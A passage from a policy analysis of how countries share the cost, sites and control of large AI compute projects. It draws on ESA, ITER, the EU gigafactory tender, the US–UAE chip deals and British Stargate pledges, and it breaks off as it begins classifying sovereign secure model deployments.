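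Inviting the chipmakers' home country to join would not help. If the United States paid half of the budget and its firms won three-quarters of the contracts, its coefficient would be 1.5 and the other members' combined coefficient would be 0.5. The project could do little to correct that, since few firms elsewhere could supply the equipment. Fair return on contracts is therefore less useful to members in a compute project than in a space programme, and hosting the site matters more to them.

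A member that pays in kind hands over equipment or services instead of cash, so its own firms do the work from the start. In a compute project, it could build one of the datacenters itself. With agreed work shares, governments divide the work among their industries before it begins, often in proportion to how many units each plans to buy. Forethought's proposal to put half of an international AI project's datacenters in the United States is a similar agreed share, but of sites rather than factory work. Under fair return, by contrast, the project collects cash, runs competitions and corrects the imbalances afterwards.

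### Satellites, a fusion reactor and a fighter aircraft

ESA's 1975 convention defines the coefficient much as above, but weights contracts by their technological interest, so routine work can count for less. It set a floor of 0.8, which the members have since raised. Because of the floor, companies that want to lead an ESA project choose their subcontractors partly by nationality. Supporters of the rule argue that it brings in funding. Much of ESA's budget comes from optional programmes, which governments join partly for the work their industries will get.

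In 2009 the European Court of Auditors reported on Galileo, the satellite-navigation system that the EU developed with ESA. It found that member states had intervened on behalf of their own industries and held up decisions, and that the resulting compromises contributed to delays and cost overruns. The estimated cost of the development phase had nearly doubled, to €2.1 billion, and the programme was five years late. But the auditors did not calculate how much of this came from demands for national work, and the collapse of a plan for private finance also harmed the programme. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing out ESA's rule because it fragments supply chains and duplicates capacity.

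The members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, contribute mostly components rather than cash. The EU is responsible for about 45 percent of the construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for about 9 percent each. The members agreed in advance how much credit each component earns, so a member whose factory overspends bears the extra cost itself.

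All the members wanted experience with the difficult parts, so they split those too. Europe and Japan share the production of the largest magnets, and six members made superconducting cable for them. Korean and European firms build different sectors of the same steel vessel, and welders in France join them. Sectors already delivered did not match closely enough at the joints, so the project had to stop and repair them.

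The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the estimated cost of the American contribution to ITER had risen by almost $3 billion since 2006. One reason was that hardware cost estimates rose as the designs matured, which also happens in national projects. The increase is therefore evidence that ITER's members began building before they knew the cost, and only indirect evidence against payment in kind.

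Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to divide production of the Eurofighter Typhoon roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. They planned to buy 232, 180, 121 and 87 respectively, 620 in total, so Britain got about 37 percent of the work and Spain 14 percent. Each country also got its own final assembly line. Britain later cut its order to 160. In *Management of the Typhoon Project*, the National Audit Office (2011) found that each British aircraft would cost 75 percent more than planned, and criticised over-optimistic early decisions and inefficient arrangements among the partners. Part of the increase came from spreading the development cost over fewer aircraft.

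Basing work shares on planned orders also gives a government a reason to overstate its order and cut it once the factories are running. A compute project that allocated sites by each member's forecast demand for AI would create the same incentive.

Some European governments have tried to loosen these rules. The members of OCCAR, which manages joint arms programmes, agreed to seek a balance across several programmes and years instead of calculating fair return for each programme. A compute project could similarly promise a member the next datacenter instead of part of the current one, provided that the member trusts the others to build it.

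### The square-root rule

Keith Hartley, a British defence economist, proposed a rule of thumb for the cost of this bargaining. If one country could develop an aircraft alone for *C*, *n* partners will together spend about √*n* × *C*, or *C*/√*n* each if they split it equally.

On Hartley's rule, if an aircraft would cost one country €10 billion to develop, two partners would spend €14.1 billion, or €7.1 billion each. Four would spend €20 billion, or €5 billion each, and nine would spend €30 billion, or €3.3 billion each. Each new partner lowers the others' bills even as the total rises, so governments still have a reason to add more. If nine partners could share the work without any added expense, each would pay €1.1 billion, so two-thirds of each partner's €3.3 billion is the cost of working together.

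The evidence for the rule is weak. It rests on a few European aerospace programmes, most with two to four main partners. No country built the same aircraft alone, so the comparison depends on an estimate of what that would have cost. Governments may also choose to collaborate on the most ambitious designs, which would have run over budget anyway.

With so few cases, it is also hard to tell a square root from other formulas. If each extra partner instead added a third of the national cost, two partners would spend 1.33 times the national cost, against Hartley's 1.41, and four would spend twice the national cost under either rule. With nine partners, the total would be 3.67 times the national cost under the added-third rule and 3 times under the square root. Data from programmes with two to four partners can't settle which rule is right, and the difference matters for a large AI coalition.

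The rule also fits datacenters poorly. It describes development, where partners argue about requirements, redesign parts to suit everyone and test the result repeatedly. A compute project mostly buys standard equipment, and a chip costs about the same whichever member receives it. If engineering, software and management made up 10 percent of a project's cost, and four partners doubled that part, the total would rise by 10 percent rather than 100. The rule may be a better guide to the cost of developing the model, if every member insisted on its own research team. The rule also leaves out costs particular to datacenters, such as more expensive power at some sites and slower training when the work is split across sites.

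### How the EU pays for gigafactories

The EU already has a network of smaller joint facilities called AI factories, which are supercomputing centres that offer computing time and technical help to researchers and companies, especially small ones. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides for prospective bidders, lists 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with 13 smaller "antennas" attached and €2.6 billion of investment in total. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing researcher, the EU and the host countries split the public cost equally. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

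A full-scale gigafactory would have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents and cost at least €4–5 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Private companies would lead the consortium that builds and runs it. Governments would be early customers and must state how much they will buy before bidders submit their offers.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which came into force on 20 January 2026, requires a member state that wants a gigafactory to commit, before the call for bids opens, to finance its share of any winning project on its territory. In practice, EuroHPC has allowed more time, accepting indicative pledges when the call opened and requiring binding ones six weeks before bids were due.

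Pledging gives a government little say over what it pays for. In its guidance to governments, EuroHPC JU explains that a state can cap its contribution but takes no part in evaluating the bids. It also cannot restrict its pledge to bids that keep the whole gigafactory in one country, because that would give it some control over which consortia get the money. Independent experts assess the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board ranks the winners. If no consortium wins in a country that made a pledge, its government transfers nothing, though it may still buy computing time from a gigafactory abroad.

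The EU's contribution can cover up to 17 percent of the gigafactory's IT equipment cost, and one or more states must at least match it. The consortium finances the rest and pays all the running costs. The regulation allowed governments either to help buy the equipment or to commit to buying computing time of the same value, but the call uses only the second method. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the consortium therefore has to raise the money first, although it can show lenders that part of its revenue is guaranteed. Public payments start when the gigafactory begins operating and last five years. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to what they pay.

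EuroHPC divided the call into two lots, according to size:

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, full scale | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money per project, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion |

The maximums add up to €5 billion from the EU, and the states would have to supply at least as much. Only €1 billion of the EU's part is secure. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

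Large gigafactories may also reach the 17 percent limit before they reach the €1 billion maximum. The limit is a share of spending on chips, storage, networking, racks with their cooling and power, and software, but not on the building or general utilities. A consortium would need about €5.9 billion of eligible equipment to qualify for the full €1 billion. A €5 billion project could get no more than €850 million from the EU, even if it spent all its money on eligible equipment.

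This scheme ties money to territory more tightly than ESA does, but it promises less to national industry. A state's payment buys time on machines inside its borders, and the consortium may spend that revenue on American chips. The regulation reserves no share of the contracts for the host's firms. Equipment spending also determines how much public money a gigafactory can get, and a typical host has to import most of that equipment. A finance ministry that joins for the construction work is relying on the site's location to bring it, and there are doubts about whether hosting earns back what a treasury spends.

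### Why a consortium would build in several countries

Bidders can propose one gigafactory spread over several countries, as long as a single consortium runs it and fast fibre connects the sites. At least one site must reach full scale. The EU and member states will fund no more than one site per country, and each host country is only required to pay for the site on its own soil. A consortium that wants money from more than one government therefore normally has to build in more than one country.

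Additional governments help a consortium raise the national half of the funding, but they do not increase the EU's half. For example, a bid in Lot 2 needs €200 million from national governments in the first phase. If one government pledges €120 million and its neighbour €80 million, each for its own territory, a consortium that builds only in the first country is €80 million short. If it puts 48,000 H100-equivalents there and 32,000 in the neighbouring country, EuroHPC would split the EU's €200 million in the same proportion, and the EU's payment in each country would match that government's pledge.

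The tender also lets several states supply the matching money together, so the neighbour could put its €80 million into the first country's site in return for computing time. EuroHPC's guidance mentions governments reaching such agreements in advance. But the neighbour is not obliged to contribute, and its finance minister would have to defend paying for a datacenter in another country.

The scoring also favors bids that spread large sites across countries. EuroHPC awards points for scale, and in a multi-country bid it adds up the chips at all publicly funded sites that are large enough to count as gigafactories. In its own example, sites with 100,000 and 150,000 chips count as 250,000, while a third site with 20,000 adds nothing. When all the sites are in one country, the EU buys time only from the largest. A second large site therefore appears to earn points for scale only if it is in another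 country. Bidders can also score well on impact by showing that their sites strengthen several national research and business communities.

A consortium that builds abroad needs a separate legal host in each country, and each host is responsible for the EU money it receives. The consortium also has to convince the experts that the sites form one working system. A company with a strong site and a generous government may well therefore prefer to stay in one country.

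Antennas offer a cheaper way to bring in another government. An antenna is a smaller site in one country that supports a full-scale gigafactory in another, for example by providing backup or taking some of its workload. If a Lot 2 project opened with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, the antenna would get a fifth of the EU's first-phase money, or €40 million. The host government could match that amount and still get a site on its territory. An antenna adds nothing to the bid's score for scale, but it brings the bidder an extra pledge and points for impact.

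Demand for sites far exceeds the number on offer. An informal call for interest produced 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission. The EU had planned up to five gigafactories but raised the number to seven after this response, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. By the time the call opened, 18 states had signed up to the joint purchase, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain had put themselves forward for Lot 2, which has three places. If each of the seven winners built in only one country, at least 11 of the 18 states would get nothing on their soil. Multi-country bids and antennas would reduce that number, which may be part of why they appeal to both EuroHPC and the bidders.

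### Waiting for the national budgets

EuroHPC opened the call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, with bids due by 12 November (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It said it would make its selection in early 2027, and it expected the gigafactories to start within 18 months of selection and to be in at least seven member states.

In late October, the EU extended the deadline for bids to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

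On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the delay was meant to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and submit their commitments. The Lot 2 deadline stayed at 3 December. For technical reasons, companies in both lots had to resubmit their bids, including any they had already finished.

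A Lot 1 decision in early 2027 is still barely possible. The June slides allowed about seven weeks for checks and evaluation, which would put the ranking in late March. With up to 18 months for construction, the last of these gigafactories could open in autumn 2028. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) had reported a target of mid-2028.

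České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms firm, is one company hoping to build a gigafactory, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín*. Sedlák's Czech news article *Sliby vs. realita* contrasts Europe's promises to catch up with the United States in AI with the bureaucracy still delaying a Czech gigafactory. The EU announced its AI plan in April 2025, so even a site that opens on the original schedule will have taken more than three years.

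In its guidance before the call, EuroHPC JU acknowledged that governments would find it challenging to organise the funding within their national budgets, and explained that they could pledge first and set the exact amount once they knew which project had won. The November postponement suggests that some governments still needed more time.

The delay arises because governments must commit their money before companies bid. A consortium needs to know what its host government will pay, so a call that is fair to every country has to wait for the slowest finance ministry. An organisation with its own budget, such as CERN, can open a tender when it is ready, but its members have to agree on that budget first. The EU could also have saved three months in Lot 1 by leaving out the countries that were late, but this would have excluded some governments that had already signed up.

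### One site or many

Together, the seven gigafactories would open with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than the number of chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. At full scale they would have at least 600,000. Some work would be harder to do across seven smaller sites than at one site with all of that capacity, and some European researchers have argued for years that the EU should concentrate its effort.

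The argument became public in April 2024, when the European Commission's chief scientific advisers proposed an institute, distributed across Europe, to help scientists use AI. Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024) quoted Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, who wanted a new central facility with its own supercomputers. "I believe any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point", he said. He also feared that governments could satisfy a plan for a distributed institute just by renaming existing projects.

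Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, replied that the institute would involve heavy investment in new infrastructure as well as existing facilities. She said that distributing it would include all parts of Europe, and that a physical institute in one place was outdated now that people work from home. Kimmo Koski, who coordinated the consortium behind the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, added that most CERN scientists are based around the world. He thought it cheaper and better to expand what Europe already had than to start from scratch. Neither Koski nor Hoos was neutral, since LUMI was part of that existing network and Hoos had campaigned for a new centre.

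An anonymous Commission official predicted that EU states would find it difficult to agree on one location for a CERN-like facility because AI is so sensitive. The prediction was about a research institute, came two years before the gigafactory call, and doesn't show that any government had refused to agree. But the interest in gigafactories since then makes it plausible. A single site would have disappointed 17 of the 18 states in the joint purchase, and each of those 17 would have had to decide whether to keep paying.

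Hoos maintains this view in a later article with Irgens, with whom he leads a confederation of European AI laboratories. They argue that the gigafactories are not a CERN for AI, although the Commission has described them in similar terms. They attribute CERN's success partly to physical concentration, which brings together enough talent, money and equipment to solve hard technical problems. Scientists come from all over Europe and later take home what they have learned, so countries without the laboratory also benefit. Hoos and Irgens also credit CERN's treaty, stable long-term funding and independence from any one government, so one cannot tell from CERN's record how much the single site contributed.

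The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Grobert's point about working from home applies to researchers, who can use a distant computer almost as easily as one next door, but not to whether the chips themselves should be together. Hoos's case for a focal point is mainly about attracting researchers, which one well-funded laboratory could do even if it used several datacenters. The EU's plan provides neither such a laboratory nor a single machine. It gives each gigafactory to a separate consortium, which only has to offer a large undivided block of computing "on a best-efforts basis" when a government wants to train a very big model.

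CERN spreads the benefits of a single site among its members. It tracks how much business each member's firms receive. When a member's return is low, a firm from that country that bids within 20 percent of the lowest offer may get the chance to match it and take the contract. This works for a laboratory that buys magnets, vacuum equipment and civil engineering from its members, but a central AI datacenter would spend most of its money on chips that the members do not make. It would therefore have to compensate the governments that do not host it mainly with computing time, research posts or the promise of the next site.

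## Investment as the price of chips and market access

The EU's gigafactory rules set out in advance what a government pays and what it gets. Elsewhere, a country that wants a large AI datacenter usually has to negotiate with an American company that would use or run it, and with the American government, which decides whether the chips can be exported. In return, the country often has to invest, and some of that money goes to the United States.

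### What each side can withhold

The host country controls access to its market and the permits to build, so it can keep a company out of public contracts, refuse planning permission or leave a site waiting for a grid connection. A few hosts also have capital that AI companies want. OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a stake in a $20–30 billion financing round, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

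The company has its own money and the models, and it can build in another country if the host asks for too much. The supplier state, whose law governs the chips or the model's developer, controls export licences, and Nvidia needs one to ship its best chips to the Gulf.

The supplier state's leverage is the hardest for a host country to avoid. The Washington think tank IFP reports that in 2025 American companies made more than half of the investment, by value, in AI datacenters outside the United States. A host that turns down one American company will often end up negotiating with another under the same export rules. The host can threaten to buy from China, and American officials take this seriously enough to offer deals, but Chinese suppliers are well behind in large chip deployments.

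An early bargain of this kind involved G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has close ties to the government. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes how Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and to keep Chinese customers out. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies. Five months later, the US government approved advanced chips for a site in the UAE that Microsoft operates. The UAE's side of the bargain was mostly political, but a year later the US government also wanted datacenters.

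### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt datacenter campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt datacenter. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. The site covers ten square miles. At full size, it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

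G42 pays for the campus and owns the buildings, which its subsidiary Khazna builds. In the first phase, called Stargate UAE, American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are to run the AI systems inside. Chavez calls this arrangement "hybrid sovereignty" because the host owns the infrastructure while American firms control much of what happens on it. The UAE would host the project and own part of it, but operate little of it.

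The division of chips favours the American side even more. Under the preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42's own systems and 400,000 to American firms with datacenters in the country. The licences were expected to ban Chinese equipment and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights.

Chavez gives about 100,000 chips for the whole first gigawatt, which would mean 10 kilowatts per chip. xAI's Colossus, which used older hardware, needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The figure makes more sense for the first 200 megawatts, which would mean 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the full campus would hold 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports at the reported maximum.

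Saudi Arabia made two deals in the same month that divide control differently. Amazon's cloud business and HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company, said they would invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where Amazon would run the cloud service. HUMAIN also agreed to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips for datacenters that it would operate itself. A host country that wants to operate datacenters as well as house them can evidently do so, at least on paper, but HUMAIN's first chip order was much smaller than the Amazon deal.

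Delivery has been slow. Chavez found in October 2025 that Washington had not yet authorised the chips for Stargate UAE. In November the Commerce Department licensed the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, about a third of its expected annual share, and the same number for HUMAIN. By December 2026, Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of the first phase and 4 percent of the planned campus. The rest may look different. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the UAE is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target.

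The campus is later than the governments said it would be, but nineteen months from announcement to finished buildings is still fast for a datacenter of this size.

### A datacenter in America for every one in the Gulf

When it announced the campus, the White House said the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance American datacenters at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Press reports that autumn described the condition for chip licences as a dollar invested in the United States for every dollar invested in the UAE. These terms could require quite different sums, because a megawatt of capacity costs more in some places than in others, and the governments have not published a text showing which applies.

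In this case, the supplier state is demanding local investment. The United States doesn't pay for the Abu Dhabi campus or host it, but it can ask for a share of the spending because it controls the licences.

Chavez estimates that Stargate UAE could cost about $14.4 billion. If the UAE matched that dollar for dollar in the United States, its total bill would be $28.8 billion. Roughly three-quarters of a typical AI datacenter's cost is computing equipment, which the UAE has to import. That leaves about $3.6 billion, or an eighth of the total, for buildings, power and cooling at home. A finance ministry that wanted the datacenter to help the local economy would find these terms hard to accept. But the UAE has a lot of sovereign wealth to invest abroad anyway, so for its government the American half is closer to an ordinary investment than to a fee.

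The UAE may also have already committed some of the matching money. In March 2025, two months before the campus deal, it promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That January, MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, had co-founded the American Stargate project with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. If money from either commitment counts towards the match, the deal costs the UAE less than it appears to and adds less to American capacity.

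A group of middle-sized countries planning a gigawatt of AI capacity outside the United States might also be asked to match it with capacity inside the United States. No government is on record as asking this of a multinational compute project, but the Gulf terms are an obvious starting point. A full match would put half of the combined capacity in the United States, the same share that Forethought proposes for its international AI project. The members would probably do better to offer American sites from the beginning, while they could still choose sites with cheap power and secure a written right to use the chips there.

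### American rules about where chips may go

The UAE negotiated its terms a few months after the United States had tried to determine by regulation where AI would be built. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, capped chip exports to most of the world (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*).

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country, including the UAE, had a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and approved companies could import chips outside the cap.

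A large cloud company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a single authorisation for all its sites if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in those countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. With a million chips, it would have had to place at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed at most 70,000 in the UAE. American firms would have needed about 5.7 million chips worldwide to install 400,000 in the UAE, the number in the later agreement.

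These shares would have complicated any European project. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the top tier, so a consortium with sites in Germany and Poland would have faced different limits in each country, even if both governments had paid into the same fund.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It didn't create another system of tiers. Instead it kept the older licensing rules, under which the Gulf states need licences and most European countries generally don't, and negotiated the large cases one by one. This gave rich hosts a chance to negotiate for more chips than the caps would have allowed, but it also made the outcome depend on access to senior officials. IFP notes that the UAE agreements took the US government a year of intensive high-level work, which it couldn't repeat for dozens of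 countries.

The AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant for a wider range of buyers. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, software and security, and the ones the government selects get federal financing, faster licences and diplomatic help. IFP reports that the Commerce Department was months late in asking industry for proposals.

The programme's financing is also small for this industry. The two American agencies likely to provide the money have about $305 billion to commit over six years, for every kind of project, while the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. A faster licence is probably worth more to a host than a federal loan. IFP wants the programme to favour cloud services that American companies operate, at least in countries that aren't close allies, because the operator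 can see roughly how customers use the chips and can cut them off. Many host governments want a domestic datacenter to avoid that monitoring and the risk of being cut off.

In March 2026 American officials were considering a general version of the Gulf terms. According to press reports, under a draft rule governments seeking 200,000 or more chips would have been asked to invest in American AI datacenters or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew a planned rule on chip exports later that month. The draft is evidence that some officials saw the UAE's commitment as a model for other countries, but it does not show that Washington had adopted it as policy.

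Pax Silica, a declaration on technology supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025, is looser still because it is not binding and sets no location shares. It covers supply chains from minerals to datacenters. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the early signatories, Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India joined in February. A signatory may hope for more favorable treatment when it asks for chips, but it has no right to them.

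### OpenAI's offer to governments

In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme with a first goal of ten projects. OpenAI (2025) said that many countries had asked for help to build "their own Stargates", after the large American datacenter project of that name. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* traces these requests to the Paris AI summit that February. Both accounts of what governments wanted come from OpenAI, which was selling the service.

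A partner government would get help building datacenter capacity on its territory, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a national start-up fund financed by OpenAI and local investors. The government would help pay for the project at home. OpenAI also expected partner countries to invest in Stargate's growth worldwide, which it presented as a way to keep the United States in the lead in AI. OpenAI's announcement gives no ratio or minimum for this investment, so the request is much vaguer than the one the UAE accepted.

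The first projects have had mixed results:

| Project | Announced plan | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, opening from 2026 | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished, commissioning under way (December 2026) |
| Stargate Norway | 230 megawatts and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as a first customer | Microsoft to rent more than 30,000 additional chips from 2027, OpenAI to lease through Microsoft (April 2026) |
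| Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused by OpenAI (April 2026) |

The Norwegian site is in Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* praised the area's abundant hydropower, cheap energy and cool climate. Nscale, a British datacenter company, was to build the datacenter and own it equally with the Norwegian investor Aker, and OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI never concluded the deal and Microsoft rented the space instead. OpenAI now plans to lease the capacity from Microsoft, an arrangement OpenAI considers cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

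ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* compares the 30,000 chips unfavourably with the 100,000 in the original plan. This overstates the shortfall, because the 30,000 come on top of Microsoft's earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same campus, but the timetable has clearly slipped.

Norway kept the Narvik datacenter after losing the customer originally announced for it. Cheap power made the site attractive to the next company too, so somebody would probably have built there without any government programme. The British sites seem to need one.

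### British pledges a year later

Britain was in the top tier of the old Diffusion rule and could buy American chips without a special bargain. When Trump came on a state visit in September 2025, the British government wanted a list of investments to announce with a new technology agreement between the two countries, and American companies supplied one. Two of the pledges included numbers of chips, which are easier to check than the sums of money.

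The first was Stargate UK, a partnership of OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said only that the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, meaning that it would consider buying the use of them, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. It listed public services, finance and national-security partnerships as possible uses. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, nine days after that quarter ended. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted a statement that OpenAI would go ahead with the project when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. Bloomberg also noted that the company was cutting back its spending plans before a stock-market listing, so British electricity prices may be only part of the explanation.

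The project may never have been very firm. A Guardian investigation found that OpenAI had apparently not visited Cobalt Park in north-east England, one of the main sites, before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). Anonymous sources told the Guardian that the government had hurried OpenAI and Nscale into an agreement because it needed something to announce before Trump arrived. The sources may have had reasons to shift the blame onto ministers, but their account fits OpenAI's wording, which committed it to nothing. The Guardian also reported that £20 billion of an advertised £30 billion in potential investment was purely hypothetical, according to a Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026).

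Under the second pledge, Microsoft would pay for a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips at Nscale's planned £2 billion datacenter in Loughton, Essex. This was part of Microsoft's promise to spend $30 billion in Britain between 2025 and 2028. Loughton was due to get electricity by the end of 2026. In October 2026, news broke that the connection would not come until the 2030s and that Microsoft had left the project (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal the same day (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*). Nscale says it still intends to build there and is looking for other sources of power.

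Together the two projects would have given Britain about 54,000 chips at full size. More than a year after the announcements, one was on hold and the other had neither grid power nor its main customer. Other promises from the same week may have gone better, and Microsoft has not withdrawn the rest of its $30 billion. But the companies had presented these two projects as the country's largest supercomputer and its sovereign AI capacity.

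Neither failure had much to do with chips. Britain had the supplier state's goodwill and willing companies, but it lacked affordable electricity at the site on time, which only the host country could provide.

### Pledges that were coming anyway

A sceptic could say that even the pledges companies keep are often old plans announced again. Google's pledge on the British list, for example, included opening a datacenter in Waltham Cross, north of London, according to Verdict. Google had announced that datacenter in January 2024, twenty months before the state visit. It was almost finished when the two governments signed the agreement, so the agreement can't have been the reason Google built it.

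Companies have a strong incentive to do this, because a large total pleases both governments and requires no new money if the spending was already in the budget. Governments have little reason to object. The sceptic is therefore right about the headline figures, and adding them up greatly overstates what a host obtained.

It may still be possible to tell a real concession from a relabelled one. IFP suggests that the United States judge its exports programme by how long datacenters take to start operating and how heavily customers use them, since press releases about investment mean little if a site never opens or sits idle. It cites Microsoft and G42's planned 1-gigawatt datacenter in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. A host can check progress before a datacenter opens, when the planning permit is granted, the power contract is signed and the chips are installed.

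Permits and grid applications are weak evidence that a datacenter will be built, because they cost little. Britain's transmission queue contains 315 datacenter projects totaling about 73 gigawatts, while the country's peak demand last year was about 45 gigawatts, according to Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026). Most of these datacenters will never be built. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a commitment fee to identify serious developers. A developer would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when accepting a connection offer, get the money back when the site receives power, and lose it if the project leaves the queue early. The deposit for a 100-megawatt datacenter would be £24–71 million.

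Installed chips are the best evidence that a company delivered the investment it promised, but they don't show whether the bargain caused it. Microsoft may well fill Narvik with chips it would have installed there anyway. To find out what a bargain added, the host needs a record of the company's plans from before negotiations started.

A multinational compute project could include this in its agreements with companies and the supplier state. Suppose a company has 300 megawatts under construction in a country and promises 500 more in return for permits and public contracts. The agreement would list the 300 by site, and the company would meet its promise only when 800 megawatts had power and working chips. If it reached only 600 by the deadline, it would have delivered 300 of the promised 500, and the host could keep a proportionate part of a deposit like Ofgem's. The same method would work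 for datacenters that a host promises to finance in the United States. Only capacity beyond the UAE's existing plans there, including its share of Stargate, would count towards the match.

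## What a sovereign secure instance is and how large it must be

A sovereign secure instance is a running copy of a model on domestic hardware, isolated from outside networks and controlled by the host government, each to a stated degree. The degrees have to be stated because companies use the word "sovereign" for very different products. A defence ministry may want such an instance because rehearsals for war reveal plans and weaknesses. A host country can check an investment promise by counting working chips, but its defence ministry needs to know more about them, such as who could switch them off and who could read what officers type into the model.

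France and NATO have both bought systems of this general kind through ordinary commercial contracts. No government is on record as asking a multinational compute project for an instance, so the contracts are good evidence of what security ministries buy but weaker evidence of what they would demand from such a project.

### Six questions about control

How sovereign and secure a government's instance is depends on where the hardware is, who operates it, who holds the model weights, who holds the encryption keys, who supplies the updates, and whose courts can compel disclosure.

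A developer may encrypt a model's weights so that only approved software can load them. A government can then run the model in its own building, but the officers who use it cannot copy, inspect or retrain it.

A judge can order a cloud company that holds the encryption key to hand over readable files, but if the ministry holds the key instead, the company can hand over only encrypted ones. This protects data on a disk, but a model cannot work on encrypted text, so the machine has to decrypt each request before answering it. An operator with enough access to the machine could read the text at that moment.

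Whoever writes a site's software updates could stop sending them or hide something harmful in them. An air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, receives updates on physical media, and its staff can test them before installation. But few governments could find a well-hidden flaw in a large cloud company's code, and a site that refuses updates keeps its old security holes.

The CLOUD Act applies only to data that an American provider controls, so a provider with no remote access and no encryption keys has little to hand over to a US court. The US government could still order the provider to stop supplying the customer.

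### From a cloud region to the weights themselves

Deployments fall into four classes, depending on the answers to these questions. The table gives the typical answers for each class, but a contract can differ on any of them.

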